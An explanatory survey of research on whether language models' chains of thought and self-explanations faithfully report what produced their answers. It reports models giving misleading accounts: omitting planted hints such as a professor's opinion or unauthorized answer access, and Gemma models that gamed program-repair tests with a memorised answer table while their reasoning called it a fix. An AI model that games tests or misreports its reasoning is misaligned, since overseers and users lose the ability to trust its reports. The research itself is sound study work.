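# Teaching language models to explain their answers and signal internal conflict

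## What it means for a model to explain itself or report a conflict

A large language model is a neural network that generates text; assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Besides an answer, such a model can generate steps towards that answer, an estimate of its confidence, reasons given afterwards, or a warning that its instructions contradict one another. Developers can request these outputs in the prompt (the text the model receives) or train the model to produce them. A doctor or fact-checker who knows why a model gave an answer can better decide whether to rely on it. But an explanation provides that knowledge only if it matches what produced the answer, and nothing in how these models work guarantees that it does.

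### How a model produces text, and what training rewards

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The same loop produces answers, explanations and statements such as "I am 90% sure", and the network has no separate channel for reporting on its own computation.

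Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, and it usually happens in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, most of it by human writers. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes next-token prediction as the fundamental training objective of modern language models. For a text of *n* tokens, the quantity that training tries to make small is

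$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The training loss falls when the model gives a high probability to whatever the writer put next. The explanations in the training text are people's explanations of people's decisions, so a model that convincingly continues "I chose this because" has learned what people tend to write after those words.

Fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss formula as pretraining but applies it to sample conversations. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a paper on one network design, compares the two losses. In fine-tuning, only the assistant's tokens count toward the loss, while the user's tokens serve as context. If the examples include explanations, the model gets better at writing similar ones. But whoever wrote those explanations could not see what the network would compute when it gave the same answer.

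In reinforcement learning, a model generates several responses, a scoring procedure grades each one as a whole, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In one common version, the scores come from human preferences: people compare responses, and a second model learns to predict which they would choose. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that this trains models to give explanations that sound right, since raters reward what seems coherent to them. They did not test the claim experimentally, but it is plausible because raters can read the explanation but can't see the model's computation.

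In another version the scores come from an automatic check. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For its first model, R1-Zero, it sampled 16 responses to each mathematics, coding or logic question and gave each a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Each response then received a score relative to its group,

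$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

and training raised the probability of responses with a positive score and lowered the rest. What the reasoning said did not enter into the reward. Suppose two of the 16 responses reach the correct answer, one by steps that the model really depended on and the other by a tidy derivation that had no effect on the result. Both earn the same reward.

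R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for the finished R1, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on thousands of conversational examples and a reward for staying in one language. That reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. A later stage added preference rewards. The helpfulness score covered only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, while the harmlessness score also covered the reasoning. Some of these rewards therefore affect how the reasoning text reads.

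A model's account of itself can still be true. R1-Zero's accuracy on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training as its responses grew longer, and if the written steps contributed to that gain, the text and the answer have some real connection. But a true account would be a by-product of training, so a developer who wants one by design has to build a reward for it.

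### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

A chain of thought is text in which a model works towards an answer before giving it. A self-explanation is the account a model gives, when asked, of why it answered as it did. Usage varies. Agarwal and colleagues count chains of thought as self-explanations, and so does *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026). The distinction is useful because an explanation written after an answer cannot have caused it, while a chain of thought might have.

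Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the two orders as probabilities. With a chain of thought, the model first draws reasoning *r* from *p(r | x)*, where *x* is the prompt, and then an answer *y* from *p(y | x, r)*. The answer is conditioned on the reasoning, so the reasoning can affect it. When the explanation *z* comes after the answer, the model draws *y* from *p(y | x)* and then *z* from *p(z | x, y)*. The explanation cannot have contributed to the answer in this case, and at most it can correctly describe what did.

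Reasoning written before the answer is not guaranteed to explain it either. The prompt *x* still appears in *p(y | x, r)*, so something in the prompt can influence the answer directly while the reasoning covers other things. For both kinds of text, Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking a model to explain itself can change its answers. The explanation may therefore belong to a different decision from the one the model would have made without the request.

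### Plausible and faithful

Suppose a user asks which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars, (A) carbon dioxide or (B) nitrogen, and adds "I think it's B". The model answers B. When asked why, it replies that nitrogen is a stable gas and dominates the atmospheres of Earth and Saturn's moon Titan. Without the user's remark, the model consistently answers A when the question is repeated. The remark changed the answer, but the explanation doesn't mention it.

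Those facts are true, and they might persuade a reader who doesn't know much about Mars. The explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, but it isn't faithful, because a faithful explanation correctly reports what produced the answer. This form of the distinction owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who warned in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers were conflating the two. Faithfulness is also separate from whether the answer is correct. If the user had suggested A to a model that would otherwise have said B, the answer would have been right, but an explanation that omitted the suggestion would have been just as unfaithful. A model can also give a wrong answer and faithfully report the mistaken reasons behind it.

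For a single factor, such as the user's remark, a faithful explanation can be defined as one that mentions the factor if and only if it changed the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) records two yes-or-no values for each question: whether inserting the factor changed the decision, and whether the explanation mentions it. The correlation between the two values over a set of questions gives a score. If, in an invented example, the remark changes 40 of 100 answers and the model mentions it in 10 of those 40 cases and in 5 of the other 60, the correlation is about 0.23. Mentioning the remark every time would not help, because the explanations would then carry no information about when it mattered.

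Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so someone can always find a case where it fails.

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its use. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a student who asks for the value of 5! wants to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, even if the model recalled 120 from memory. But a physician reading an epilepsy prediction would be misled by a plausible explanation about blood counts if the model relied on the day of the week of the appointment. Faithfulness and plausibility need not conflict. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports that they rose together across the models it compared, though the comparison was small and another language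 model graded plausibility.

### Confidence, and three senses of conflict

Stated confidence is how sure a model says it is. It is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is easier to check than faithfulness because many questions have known answers. It is also a different property, since a model could become calibrated by learning which kinds of questions it tends to get right, even if its stated confidence depended little on how it reached any particular answer.

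"Internal conflict" covers three situations, and they call for different tests.

An instruction conflict exists when a prompt contains two instructions that the model cannot both follow in full. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, study conflicts where neither instruction outranks the other. For example, one prompt tells the model to be both a buyer and a seller, with equal standing and no rule for choosing. Many real conflicts are easier to resolve because developers rank the sources of instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposes that models defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict. Such a ranking gives the model a correct way to resolve the conflict. Without one, the model has to make a choice that the user may want to know about. Conflict disclosure means telling the user, without being asked, that a conflict exists. It should be measured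 separately from recognition, because Lee and colleagues found that models admit an incompatibility far more readily when asked directly than while doing a task.

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between what a model learned in training and what a document in its prompt says. For example, a news article in the prompt may correctly name a chief executive who was appointed after the model's training data end. In other cases the document is wrong. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) lists both outdated training data and planted misinformation among the causes, so always trusting the same side will sometimes fail. The survey also applies the term to contradictions between two documents and contradictions within what the model has learned, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses this three-way division.

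Answer disagreement means that a model gives different answers when the same question is sampled repeatedly. For example, seven out of ten runs might date a treaty to 1912 and three to 1913. A user who sees only one run can't tell that the answers vary. Answer disagreement overlaps with Xu and colleagues' third category, in which inconsistent training data lead a model to give different answers when a question is reworded. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) found only two notable earlier studies of that case. The overlap is partial because samples also differ when the model has learned nothing definite about the treaty and the random choice of tokens determines the date.

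None of the three implies anything about feelings. An instruction conflict is in the prompt, so a reader can find it before the model responds. The other two are mismatches between texts and outputs, which a researcher can establish by comparing them. If a model writes "I feel torn between these instructions", that sentence is also an output, and it may or may not come from a real contradiction in the prompt.

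### Why ground truth is hard to get

A researcher can check a model's arithmetic answer against the correct one, but has no such reference for checking its explanation of why it answered B. The true cause is a computation over billions of numbers, and no general method turns it into reasons that a person would recognise. Human judges can't determine whether an explanation is faithful either. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, a judge who could do so would already understand the model and have no use for the explanation. They also rule out comparison with human-written reasons, because those describe how the model ought to have decided.

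Researchers can change something and watch the output. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, illustrate this with a résumé. The model, Llama 2, rejected a candidate for a senior software job. When asked for an edit of at most five words that would reverse the decision, it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. Given the edited résumé in a fresh session, the model accepted the candidate. The fresh session matters because in the old one, the model might have accepted the candidate simply to match what the conversation had asked for.

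Passing the test shows that the edit is enough to change the model's decision, but not how the model found the edit. Madsen and colleagues concede that a model might pass by consistently imitating human judgement in both steps, without any knowledge of itself. Failing is even weaker evidence, because a differently worded request might have produced a better explanation.

Herrewijnen and colleagues are more sceptical of such tests. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. Models sometimes still name a review's sentiment after researchers delete every word that expressed it. Repeated runs and harmless control edits address the first two problems fairly well. The third is harder to address because the model may then answer from memory. Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that a model has any access to the process behind its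 outputs.

That last doubt looks too strong. The same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, and within one conversation the network reuses intermediate results from earlier tokens, so a model could have some access to how it produced its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers evidence of such access across 18 models. A model's self-explanations helped predict what it would do, and did so better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, including stronger models. This advantage is called privileged access. However, an explanation can help with prediction without giving a complete account of the causes.

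Any test of an explanation must be able to contradict it, and must rest on something the explanation cannot influence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which examines a technique for putting a network's internal activity into words, sets out this requirement. As an example of failure, it cites some explanation methods that give the same output after researchers have randomised the model's weights. The main kinds of study meet the requirement in different ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

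| Kind of study | What researchers do | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on the reasoning text | Cut, alter or replace the chain of thought | Whether the answer depends on the written steps |
| Planted hints | Add a cue to the prompt, then remove it | Whether the model leaves out an influence that the researchers put there |
| Prediction tests | Use an explanation to predict answers to changed inputs | Whether the explanation carries information about the model's behaviour |
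| Training experiments | Reward or demonstrate accurate self-reports | Whether training can produce them, and whether they carry over to new cases |
| Measurements inside the network | Read or alter internal activity during a run | Whether the explanation agrees with the causes that researchers can identify |
| Calibration studies | Compare stated confidence with accuracy | Whether "80% sure" means right 80% of the time |
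| Conflict tests | Put a contradiction in front of the model | Whether the model mentions it unasked |
| Developers' reports | Publish results on their own models | How particular products behave, often on evidence that outsiders cannot check |
| Studies with readers | Have people make decisions with and without explanations | Whether explanations help people, which can happen without faithfulness |

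## Whether the written reasoning does any work

Early models that explained their answers learned from explanations people had written. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added such explanations to a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. According to *NILE* (2020), which uses the same data, crowd workers highlighted the words that could explain the correct label and then wrote an explanation containing them.

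Sun traces chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is asked for its reasoning before its answer, to two papers from 2022. Wei and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, and the model imitated their steps. Kojima and colleagues gave no examples and told the model to think step by step. With both methods, models solved more multi-step problems.

*STaR* (2022) turned the idea into a training method. A model writes reasoning for many problems, and when its answer is wrong, it is given the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads there. The model is then trained on the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, including reasoning written after it was given the answer, and the cycle repeats. Performance improved on symbolic and everyday reasoning. But on yes-or-no questions, which a model often gets right by luck, the method also kept many poor rationales. Later reasoning models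 such as DeepSeek-R1 learn by reinforcement learning, which also favors reasoning that ends in the right answer.

### What higher accuracy shows

Writing out steps can raise a model's score substantially. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared answers with and without written steps on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 55 percentage points higher with the steps.

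Such gains make sense because a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing a longer text gives it more computation in total. It can also store an intermediate result in the text and read it again later. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this lets a network of the usual type solve problems it cannot solve in a single pass. But Garcia (2026) notes in *The Last Word Often Wins* that the proof concerns what such networks could do, and a given model may not use its text that way.

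When accuracy rises with written reasoning, the text is almost certainly contributing something, but it may not be contributing what it appears to. Some networks can use meaningless filler tokens for computation, in which case the text helps through its length, whatever the words are. Accuracy is also an average over many questions. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right without written steps and 80 with them, it could have answered most of those 80 anyway, and a reader can't tell from one chain of thought whether the model needed the steps for that question.

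### Four ways to alter the text

A more direct approach is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four such tests that researchers still use. Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a shop has left if it starts with 3 boxes of 14 and sells 17, and it writes "3 × 14 = 42. 42 − 17 = 25. The answer is 25."

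| Test | What the model now receives | If it still answers 25 | If its answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the text short | "3 × 14 = 42", then a request for the answer | It did not need the subtraction in writing | It needed the missing text |
| Inserting an error | "3 × 14 = 45", from which it continues | It ignored the error or corrected it | An answer of 28 means that it carried the error forward |
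| Paraphrasing | "Three boxes of fourteen hold forty-two", from which it continues | The meaning of the step was enough | Something about the original wording mattered |
| Filler | A row of dots instead of the reasoning | It did not need the content | It needed the content |

The tests showed that truncating or corrupting the reasoning can lower accuracy, so at least some of its content matters. But almost every result in the table can also be interpreted another way.

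In the first row, a wrong answer after a cut might mean that the model needed the rest of its reasoning, or that partial reasoning is worse than none. *Broken Chains* (2026) gave four commercial models only part of their usual token budget on competition mathematics. Gemini got 67% right with no reasoning and 17% with truncated reasoning. Some of that drop could be because the partial reasoning misled the model.

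The effect of inserting an error is even harder to interpret. If the model continues with "wait, 3 × 14 is 42" and answers 25, it has noticed the error and corrected it. It used its written reasoning more than a model that ignored the line, but a test that compares only final answers gives both the same score.

Lanham and colleagues used paraphrasing to look for a hidden code, meaning information in the model's choice of words that a human reader would miss. Rewording should destroy such a code. They reworded more and more of the text from the beginning and let the model finish the rest. For most tasks, the share of unchanged answers rose smoothly as the reworded part grew, as one would expect if the meaning carried the information. The curve was somewhat flatter on two reasoning datasets, but they concluded that a code was not an important source of accuracy there either. Paraphrasing could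 also change an answer when there was no code. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that it removes expressions of doubt, which often come just before a model corrects itself. Without them the reasoning became shorter and less accurate.

A test that replaces the written reasoning with filler, such as dots, should also be compared with one that has no text at all. If the model answers 25 both with dots and with no text, it could solve the problem from the question alone. If it does better with dots than with no text, the extra tokens themselves are improving its answers.

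### Reading a finished chain and writing a new one

Garcia found a more basic problem with studies that give a model a completed chain with some steps corrupted. Chains in standard mathematics benchmarks end with a line such as "The answer is 25". When Garcia corrupted the last third of such chains, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, dropped from 97% to 21%. When Garcia deleted only the answer line and then corrupted the last third, accuracy dropped from 96% to 92%. The first drop was larger because the model had mostly been copying the stated answer, so it isn't evidence that the important reasoning happens in the last steps.

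In another experiment, the reasoning was correct but the last line gave a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed that line in 63% to 100% of cases. Phi-4, with 14 billion, did so in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in about 1%. Larger models seem less prone to this, at least on school arithmetic.

In some settings, the effect also appears in larger models. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), Qwen3 models answered questions that require combining information from several documents, which stayed in the prompt during every test. Replacing the correct answer throughout the reasoning with the title of an irrelevant paragraph made 40% to 64% of previously correct answers wrong. Deleting the step closest to the key evidence made only 5% to 16% wrong. Even the 32-billion-parameter model lost 40% to 47% of its correct answers when the answer in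 its reasoning was replaced.

Garcia also found that models generating their own reasoning settled on an answer early in under 5% of cases. A model can therefore work through its steps as it writes them, yet take its answer from the last line when given a finished chain. Corruption tests on finished chains measure how the model uses a chain it is given, though researchers usually want to know whether it works through the steps as it writes. Garcia recommends that a study at least report how well the model does when given only the question, note where the chain states its answer, and corrupt every position instead of a chosen few.

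### Steps that make no difference

More recent studies examine steps one at a time. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each step by slightly altering its numbers and measuring how much the probability of the model's original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too, because a step may matter only when the others fail. The score is the average of the two effects, ignoring their signs:

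$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

In a made-up example, changing "42 − 17 = 25" to "42 − 17 = 26" lowers the probability of 25 from 0.95 to 0.85 when the multiplication before it is intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when the multiplication is also wrong. The step's score is the average of the two drops, ½(0.10 + 0.40) = 0.25.

Many real steps score close to zero. On MATH, a benchmark of harder problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. Most were intermediate calculations, and they appeared between steps that mattered.

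One objection is that two steps can back each other up, so altering either one alone changes nothing. Zhao and colleagues partly answer this by deleting many steps together. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened chains. Its average reasoning length on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

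*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the earliest point in a model's written reasoning where the text so far is enough to reproduce the final answer. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, corrupting numbers before that point did much more damage than corrupting them afterwards. After that point, the model often seemed to question or recheck its answer.

Those passages may still reflect real checking, since a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged. To test whether the model uses a check, researchers have to introduce an error for it to catch. Zhao and colleagues do this by altering earlier numbers while leaving a correct checking step in place. In one of their examples the model follows the check and recovers the right answer, but in another it ignores the check and gives the wrong one.

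Basu and Chakraborty use a simpler method that works on commercial models, whose internal probabilities outsiders usually can't see. They delete one sentence of reasoning at a time and ask for the answer again. The results varied widely across 16 models. Deleting a sentence changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini about 88% of the time on both movie-review sentiment and GSM8K. It changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time on sentiment and 9% on GSM8K. DeepSeek-V3.2's answer changed 4% of the time on GSM8K, even though written steps had raised its score by 55 points. The pencil problem suggests how a model can need its reasoning as a whole but not any single sentence. Without "3 × 14 = 42", the next line still reads "42 − 17 = 25", so the missing result is easy to recover.

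They attribute high scores to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but their evidence for this is thin. Nemotron-Ultra, which they don't count among the models trained this way, reached 89% on GSM8K, and models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters averaged 55%. Some of their comparisons without reasoning also look wrong. Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% on sentiment when told to answer directly, and 0% when they varied the format of the request. They conclude that it cannot do the task without written steps, but the task has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests a fault in producing or collecting the answers.

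A smaller experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The model wrote about 18 steps instead of 12, but the share of steps whose removal changed the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. The instruction changed how the model described its reasoning but had almost no effect on how much the answer depended on that reasoning.

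### Removing a step from the network

All these tests leave the model's weights unchanged. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, object that a model can restore from its weights whatever researchers delete from its written reasoning, so they change the weights. Suppose a model answers that a copper wire will light a bulb, and one of its steps is that copper conducts electricity. The researchers briefly train the model to make that sentence less probable, then ask the question again without any written reasoning. If the answer changes, the original answer relied on what the step described.

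Each reasoning step was unlearned separately, in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model and the dataset, unlearning at least one step changed the answer to between 22% and 71% of questions. Inserting errors in the text changed the answer to between 16% and 65%. Unlearning changed the answer more often in 12 of the 16 comparisons, which suggests that tests on the text alone miss some reasoning that the model uses.

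Retraining a network can have side effects, so they also checked other questions from the same dataset. On average, about 97% of those answers stayed the same. The other 3% matter because a typical chain had about five steps, and one changed answer was enough for the whole chain to count as faithful. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of changing an answer by accident, about 14% of chains would pass by accident. Most of the reported rates are far above that, but the lowest are not. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove a chain unfaithful, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer.

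Tutek and colleagues also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the answer. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning the step, so people were poor judges of which steps influenced the model's answer.

The many available tests may not all measure the same thing. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models to do better on one test and then gave them the others. Training on one of Lanham's four tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. If the tests measured a single property, the improvement should have carried over more reliably. Training on the unlearning test more often improved scores on the tests that don't change the weights, in 24 of 30 comparisons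 and 23 of 25. A developer who reports progress on one test may therefore have made little progress on the others.

### Training the answer to depend on the reasoning

If the answer doesn't depend on the text, a developer can try to train it to. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, propose a method called Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization, which other work cites as Causal Consistency Regularization. During training, an automatic editor breaks the logic of the model's reasoning, for example by turning a minus sign into a plus. The model incurs a penalty if its answer stays the same. For a question *x*, reasoning *T* and broken reasoning *T′*, training minimises

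$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid T, x)\,\|\,p(y \mid T', x)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers. The second measures how much the model's answer probabilities differ between the original and the broken text, and the minus sign means that training favors a larger difference. The constant λ sets the weight of this difference.

Breaking the logic in the model's written reasoning changed 22% of its correct answers on GSM8K after ordinary fine-tuning, and 85% after training with the new method. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.5%. Types of edits not used in training still changed 64% to 76% of answers.

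But these figures measure almost exactly what the training rewarded. Akter and colleagues also give an example that shows a drawback. When an edit leaves the line "20 + 8 = 12" in the reasoning, an ordinary model still answers 12, while the trained model answers 28. They take this as proof that the trained model depends on the text, and it is, but 28 is the wrong answer to a question the model could still read. A careful person who found that line in their notes would go back to the problem. Basu and Chakraborty similarly report that models that depended more on their steps were more likely to go along with a user's mistaken opinion.

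In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) describe how information should flow from the prompt *P* through the chain of thought *C* to the answer *A*. They want the reasoning to have three properties. It should be sufficient, meaning that someone who reads it has little doubt about the answer (the entropy *H(A | C)* is low). It should be complete, meaning that for someone who has read it, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer (*I(P; A | C)* ≈ 0). And it should be necessary, meaning that changing the reasoning changes the answer. A chain can have any one of these properties without the others.

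The training method keeps the usual reward for correct answers but changes how the network learns from it. In CoT Gradient, the version that worked most consistently, only computation at the reasoning tokens can directly alter the weights, so a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer gets less reinforcement. Counterfactual Simulation Training instead changes the reward itself.

One experiment trained Gemma models on program repair and rewarded them for passing a visible set of tests. The models learned to cheat by writing a table that matched each test input to its expected output instead of fixing the program. After ordinary reinforcement learning, their reasoning was about bugs and edge cases and almost never showed the table. With CoT Gradient and two related methods, the table usually appeared in the reasoning as well. A fourth method, which also aimed to block the shortcut, did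 not help. The cheating continued, and models trained with any of the methods passed only about 32% of the hidden tests.

That helps anyone monitoring the model, because the evidence is now written out, but the reasoning is still not an honest account. In the examples that Jia and colleagues print, it introduces the table of memorised answers with words such as "Here is a corrected version". Someone who relied on that description would miss the trick, though a programmer would spot it from the code.

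### Driving the answer and reporting its cause

Suppose the pencil question comes with the remark "My teacher says it's 31", and the model writes "3 × 14 = 48. 48 − 17 = 31. The answer is 31." Suppose also that the answer depends on those lines, so that cutting or changing them changes it. The chain also does well on Jia and colleagues' criteria: it determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing once the chain is known, and the model needs it. Yet the model wrote the false multiplication because of the teacher's remark, which the chain never mentions. Every test in this family would pass this explanation, even though it leaves out the most important fact about how the answer came about.

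Jia and colleagues present their three properties as requirements for faithfulness, so the example doesn't contradict them, but it does affect how to read some of their results. In one experiment, they trained a model on mathematics without hints and then gave it wrong ones. With CoT Gradient, the model followed the wrong hints about as often as a conventionally trained model, but "implicit" mentions of the hint reached about 90% of the cases where it followed one. In their arithmetic experiment, an implicit mention means that the hinted value appears somewhere in the reasoning. The pencil chain would count, since it contains 31. Explicit mentions stayed stable under CoT Gradient and declined under ordinary training, which is better evidence that the method keeps the hint's influence visible.

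Jia and colleagues' comparison of two existing models is another reason for caution. When a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54%. Yet the reasoning mattered less to Qwen3-8B on one measure of necessity, which compares a model's answers with and without access to its reasoning. The researchers attribute this result to a bias in the measure, and another measure, based on how sensitive the answer is to each token, ranked the models as expected. But a developer who had relied on the first measure would have picked the model that acknowledged hints less often.

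*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) mathematically defines two separate dimensions of a reasoning step. One is whether the step leads to the answer. The other is whether its contribution comes from its meaning or from information that its meaning doesn't convey. A step can therefore lead straight to the answer and still be unfaithful.

Written reasoning can also be accurate without having caused the answer. A model might work out 3 × 14 and subtract 17 internally, answer 25, and only then write down those two calculations. Tutek and colleagues included only questions that the model answered the same way with and without written reasoning, so the text had made no difference to the answer. For many of those questions, making the model unlearn a step still changed the answer, which suggests that the text had described knowledge the model was using anyway. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*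 (2025) applies the same test to chains that had failed to mention a hint, on the view that an explanation can leave out one influence and be right about others.

A low score on a text-editing test is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is false, and a high score is weak evidence that it is complete. Editing the reasoning can reveal which written steps matter, but it can't reveal the teacher's remark, which was never in the text. Researchers have to change the prompt to catch that kind of omission.

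## Whether models admit to using a planted hint

Researchers can catch a model leaving out something like the teacher's remark only if they already know that something in the prompt changed its answer. The easiest way to know this is to add a hint to a question and check that the answer changed. Researchers then read the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the hint.

### How the test works

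Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked the model QwQ-32b-Preview which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. It correctly chose (A) Mississippian. When they added that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, it switched to (B) Hohokam. In one response, the model acknowledged the professor's influence, writing that Mississippian seemed to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it claimed that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds, without acknowledging that the professor's opinion had changed its answer.

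Researchers repeat this over hundreds of questions and keep the cases where the answer switched to the hinted one. Another language model usually acts as judge and decides whether each chain of thought credits the hint. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) writes the result as a fraction. If $a_i$ is the answer to question *i* without the hint, $b_i$ the answer with it and $h_i$ the hinted answer, then

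$$\text{mention rate} = \frac{\#\{i : a_i \neq h_i,\; b_i = h_i,\; \text{the reasoning credits the hint}\}}{\#\{i : a_i \neq h_i,\; b_i = h_i\}}$$

Suppose a model answers 500 four-option questions and, after a hint is added, switches to the hinted option on 120 of them. If 36 of those 120 chains of thought cite the hint as a reason for the answer, the mention rate is 36/120, or 30%.

Some of the 120 answers might have switched to the hinted option even without the hint, because models often answer differently on a second run. In those cases the chain of thought had no influence to report, so counting them makes the rate too low. Switches to the other options give an estimate of how many such cases there are. Suppose 20 answers moved to an option that was neither the original answer nor the hinted one. Each question has two such options, so about 10 answers moved to each by chance, and presumably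 about 10 moved to the hinted option by chance as well. The corrected rate is 36/(120 − 10), or about 33%.

This correction assumes that a guessing model is equally likely to pick any option. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, objects to this assumption in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) and says that Anthropic's hint research also made it. A model that has ruled out two options guesses between the other two, one of which is probably right. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions without any hint. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time, and got 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included hints pointing to the correct answers, the model would have appeared to use the hint in those 16 cases without admitting it.

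Hints that point to wrong answers largely avoid this problem. *CRoS* (2026) uses wrong hints, keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without them, and asks for open-ended answers, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. Chua and Evans also used hints that usually pointed to wrong answers. They found that most of their hints changed 10% to 30% of answers, while about 1% to 5% changed for unrelated reasons.

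### The early results

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts for difficult reasoning tasks, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. The models included GPT-3.5, which predates the training methods that produced DeepSeek-R1.

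Chua and Evans asked whether reasoning models do better. When the hint was the professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence in 59% of switched cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. But the rate depended on the hint. When a black square marked the suggested option, as it had marked the right answers in earlier examples, R1 described the square's influence only 25% of the time. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no response from any model cited this as the reason the answer had changed.

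They suspect that preference rewards explain the gap between the two kinds of model. A response that includes "I should respect the professor's choice" looks weaker than one that confidently argues for Hohokam, and the scorer can't see that the confident argument is false. They had no access to the reward models that developers used, so they asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses. It usually gave higher scores to the ones that left out the hint. This is only indirect evidence, but it fits the argument by Agarwal and colleagues that human raters reward explanations that sound right.

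The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They used six types of hint: an expert's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, a visual pattern, hidden metadata containing an answer, code from a grading system, and an answer supposedly obtained without authorization. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

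Chains of thought that left out the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. Models also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

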